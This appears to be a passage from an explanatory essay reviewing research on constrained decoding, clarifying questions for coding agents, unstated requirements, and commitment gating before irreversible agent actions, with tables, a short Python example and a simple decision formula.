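A verified plan solves the problem as written, even if the request left out something important. Suppose a user asks for four days in Rome for under 900 euros and doesn't mention that one traveller uses a wheelchair. A plan with a third-floor room and no lift can satisfy every critic. Kambhampati and colleagues recognize that real requests are often incomplete and have the user fill in the problem with the model's help before the loop starts. But Gundawar and colleagues chose tasks that contain all the necessary information, so their results don't measure how well this step works.

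### Restricting the answer as the model writes it

*Constrained decoding* applies the rule much earlier, before the model picks each token. Software gives zero probability to every token that would break a required format and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Developers use it to get output that other programs can read, often in JSON, a text format with named fields such as "reasoning" and "answer".

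Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested whether requiring a set format harms a model's reasoning. They tested five models from 2024 on school maths, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. They also tested classification, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Each model answered in free text, in free text that a second step converted to the format, in a format requested by the prompt, or in a mode that enforces valid JSON. They averaged results over nine prompts to reduce the effect of wording.

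Reasoning generally got worse as the format restriction tightened, while classification often got better. One cause was the order of the fields. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before reasoning. Some losses may have had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's maths score fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but about 60% of its JSON responses in maths were unreadable.

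The company .txt, which makes software for constrained output, published a rebuttal. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free and restricted versions used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of Llama 3 8B's free-text responses, accuracy was 57% with that method, 35% with a strict text pattern and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

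Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained output scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on all three: 78% against 77% in maths, 77% against 73% on the letter task and 44% against 41% on the swapped-objects task. The differences are small, and the letter task has only 150 questions, but the results show no sign that constraining output lowers this model's accuracy.

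In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced that result and then tried GPT-4o mini with prompts that contained no examples.

| Task (GPT-4o mini) | Tam: free text | Tam: fixed fields | Castillo: free text | Castillo: fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.6 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Swapped objects | 82.9 | 81.8 | 95.1 | 89.8 |

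With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap on the swapped objects grew to 26.8 percentage points (92.7% against 65.9%). Bad prompts therefore explain much but not all of the original finding.

### Reasoning first, format afterwards

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss. Suppose the question is whether a chain of flights connects two airports, and the format allows only "yes" or "no". The model must then answer in one step, however large the flight network is. The paper proves that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem in general in this format, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same. If the format also lets the model write out its working first, a suitably built model can solve it.

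The CRANE method switches the constraint on and off. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, "<<". The software then permits only valid expressions until the closing marker, ">>", after which the model writes freely again.

In one problem, a hired vehicle comes with some free hours, then has a price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later hour. Suppose, with invented values, that the hire lasts seven hours, two of them free, and that the first paid hour is 15 dollars and each later hour is double that. The total is then 15 + 4 × 30 = 135 dollars. The fully constrained model wrote a formula that met the format's rules but gives 225. The unconstrained model took the right approach but used an operation that the format doesn't allow. CRANE produced the correct formula in the required format.

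With CRANE, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38 out of 100 on problems of this kind, up from 29 with either full constraint or free reasoning. For eight other models, CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. A model may also write the opening marker too early. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by starting the constraint only when the model would otherwise end its response, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

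Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the prompt. One of them, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), found that asking six open models for a structured format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request. However, enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition maths by 59 points.

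Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning the same and varied only the constraint. For six Qwen models on the letter puzzle, enforcing the format and ruling out impossible answers added between 2.8 and 5.8 points. They also prove that, under these conditions,

probability of the correct answer with the constraint = (probability without it) / *Z*,

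where *Z* multiplies together, for each step towards the correct answer, the total probability of the tokens that the constraint allows. *Z* is at most 1, so the constraint can't lower the probability of the correct answer. If a model gives 30% to the right one-token answer, 30% to a wrong but valid one and 40% to unreadable ones, then *Z* is 0.6 and the right answer rises to 50%.

The proof requires the constraint to allow the correct answer, a condition that matters greatly when facts are missing. Take the problem about James's sprints with the length left out, and suppose the output field accepts only a whole number. If the model assigns 70% probability to "the length is missing", 20% to 900 and 10% to 540, the constraint removes the correct response and raises 900 to 67%. The output is valid, but nothing in it shows that the model had mostly favoured abstaining. *The Constraint Tax* (2026)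 warns of the same outcome, a wrong answer in a valid format, for small models that need room to reason.

A developer can fix this with little work by letting the model reason freely, constraining only the final field, and allowing "missing", with the name of the missing fact, as a value in that field. The model may still not choose "missing", but the format no longer prevents it from doing so.

### Which details a coding agent needs

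Programmers have long written code first and tested it afterwards, so coding agents resemble LLM-Modulo more than constrained decoding. But the requests these agents receive are often incomplete. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured how much this hurts their performance using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports of software problems with tests for the repairs. GPT-5 rewrote each report three times, leaving out different kinds of information. An agent running on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 43.8% of a sample with the full reports and 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

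They then trained a simple predictor to estimate success from the kinds of information present, and calculated how much each kind changed the prediction on average. The second column below gives each kind's share of the total effect. The other columns give the percentage of questions that two models asked about each kind. CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask better questions.

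| Kind of information | Share of effect | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of failure | 34% | 10.2 | 26.4 |
| How to implement the repair | 18% | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 14% | 30.2 | 19.6 |
| What the program should do instead | 11% | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Outside documents | 7% | 2.2 | 5.5 |

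An error message often gives the file and line where the program failed, which narrows the search. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that the details people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most, but their paper is inconsistent about how often each detail is omitted. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but these figures are swapped in the text.

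The user also has to be able to answer the question. Someone who reports a bug can usually paste an error message or state their Python version, but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. By that measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The measure is rough, since a real user may know more than they wrote or may have forgotten what they wrote.

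CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the report, answerable and aimed at influential information. In a test on 250 reports, a simulated user answered the questions before the agent began work. The agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without questions and 41.6% of the time with the full report. Its success rate was 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. That difference in success is only three reports, so CLARITI's real advantage is asking about two fewer questions per report.

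Without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to the clutter that unanswerable questions add, but the share of questions that were answerable had fallen only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop. The models also asked all their questions before the agent had looked at the code. An agent that first forms a theory of the bug might ask better questions.

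### Requirements that nobody states

Even a full report leaves many requirements unstated, and models often meet them anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left different requirements out of the prompt and checked whether the responses still met them. In 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, model and prompt, the responses met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

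Yang and colleagues' 41.1% figure measures success. A travel assistant adds to it by reminding a tourist about visas without being told to, which doesn't involve inventing a fact about the tourist. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites the figure as the share of the time that models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts and go on to answer, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

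Models were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) but bad at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). When developers moved to a newer version of a model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. Writing down every requirement is only a partial solution, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

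Tests can catch some bad guesses. Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill, in pence, equally among a group. An agent writes the function and two tests.

```python
def split(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)

assert split(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
assert sum(split(1000, 3)) == 1000
```

For a bill of 1,000 pence and three people, the function returns 334, 333 and 333. A simpler version that gives everyone 333 loses a penny and fails the second test. But a version that charges the extra penny to the last person instead of the first passes both tests. The user never said who should pay it. A third test could require 334, 333 and 333, but whoever writes that test decides who pays the extra penny. If the agent writes it, the test will only check the code against the agent's own guess, much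 as a booking form looks complete once the model has filled in the date.

### When to assume and when to ask

The agent could ask who pays the extra penny, or deliver the function with a note: "If the bill doesn't divide evenly, the first people on the list pay one penny more." A small extension of the earlier scoring rule shows why the note is probably better here.

Keep the cost *k* of a question and the penalty *c*, but apply *c* only to mistakes that nobody corrects. Assume that the reply to a question always leads to the right result, so asking is worth 1 − *k*. A stated assumption is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the user notices in time with probability *v* and has it corrected at a cost of *r*. Its expected value is

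*p* + (1 − *p*)[*v*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *v*)*c*],

and it beats the question when

(1 − *p*)[*vr* + (1 − *v*)(1 + *c*)] < *k*.

With *p* = 0.6, *c* = 3 and *k* = 0.1, three invented cases come out as follows.

| Case | *v* | *r* | Left side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note beside a short function | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Assume |
| Same note deep in a long report | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 | Ask |
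| Clear note, but costly to undo | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ask |

So an assumption should be easy to reverse, which keeps *r* low, and it should be visible and something the user can check, since *v* depends on both. A user who couldn't have answered a question about the order of a program's internal components can see a note about it but can't check it, so the agent should look in the code or run an experiment. But checking is sometimes easier than answering. A user who never thought about leftover pennies can look at a split of 334, 333 and 333 and say at once whether that's acceptable.

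### Blocking the action but not the discussion

An agent can make many assumptions in one task, and some of them may lead to an irreversible action. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes *commitment gating* as a safeguard. The system keeps a list of the premises behind a decision and marks each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise is *load-bearing* if the choice of action depends on it. A consequential action may go ahead only if all its load-bearing premises are committed, or if the human expert explicitly overrides the gate and the system logs the risk.

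The model may still discuss a draft premise, argue against it or suggest a test. It should ask about the premise when the answer could change the action and is worth the interruption. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence meets a standard the expert has set.

In their example, a physics teacher has a student who scores 85% on routine exercises about Newton's third law. The teacher is ready to move on, on the premise that a good score means the student understands. That premise becomes contested when the student can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. The assistant then proposes a short test in which the student explains the idea and tries an unfamiliar problem. The student fails, and the teacher changes the lesson instead of moving on.

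The same rule would suit a coding agent whose user writes, "Delete the inactive accounts." The agent can assume that "inactive" means no login for 12 months, write the query, and show the user the 4,210 accounts it selects. These steps are easy to reverse, and the list helps the user judge the assumption. The gate would block only the deletion, and only until the user confirms the 12-month cutoff. The gates on the airline's tools check a proposed call against rules and records, whereas this one checks whether the user has confirmed the assumption behind the call.

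Jain and colleagues offer a design and some predictions, but no experiment. The hardest part may be getting the agent to list its premises. If it writes the deletion query without recording that it chose 12 months, the gate has no draft premise that would make it block the query. A committed premise can also be false. A busy user may approve the 12 months without remembering that some customers log in only once every two years, to renew.
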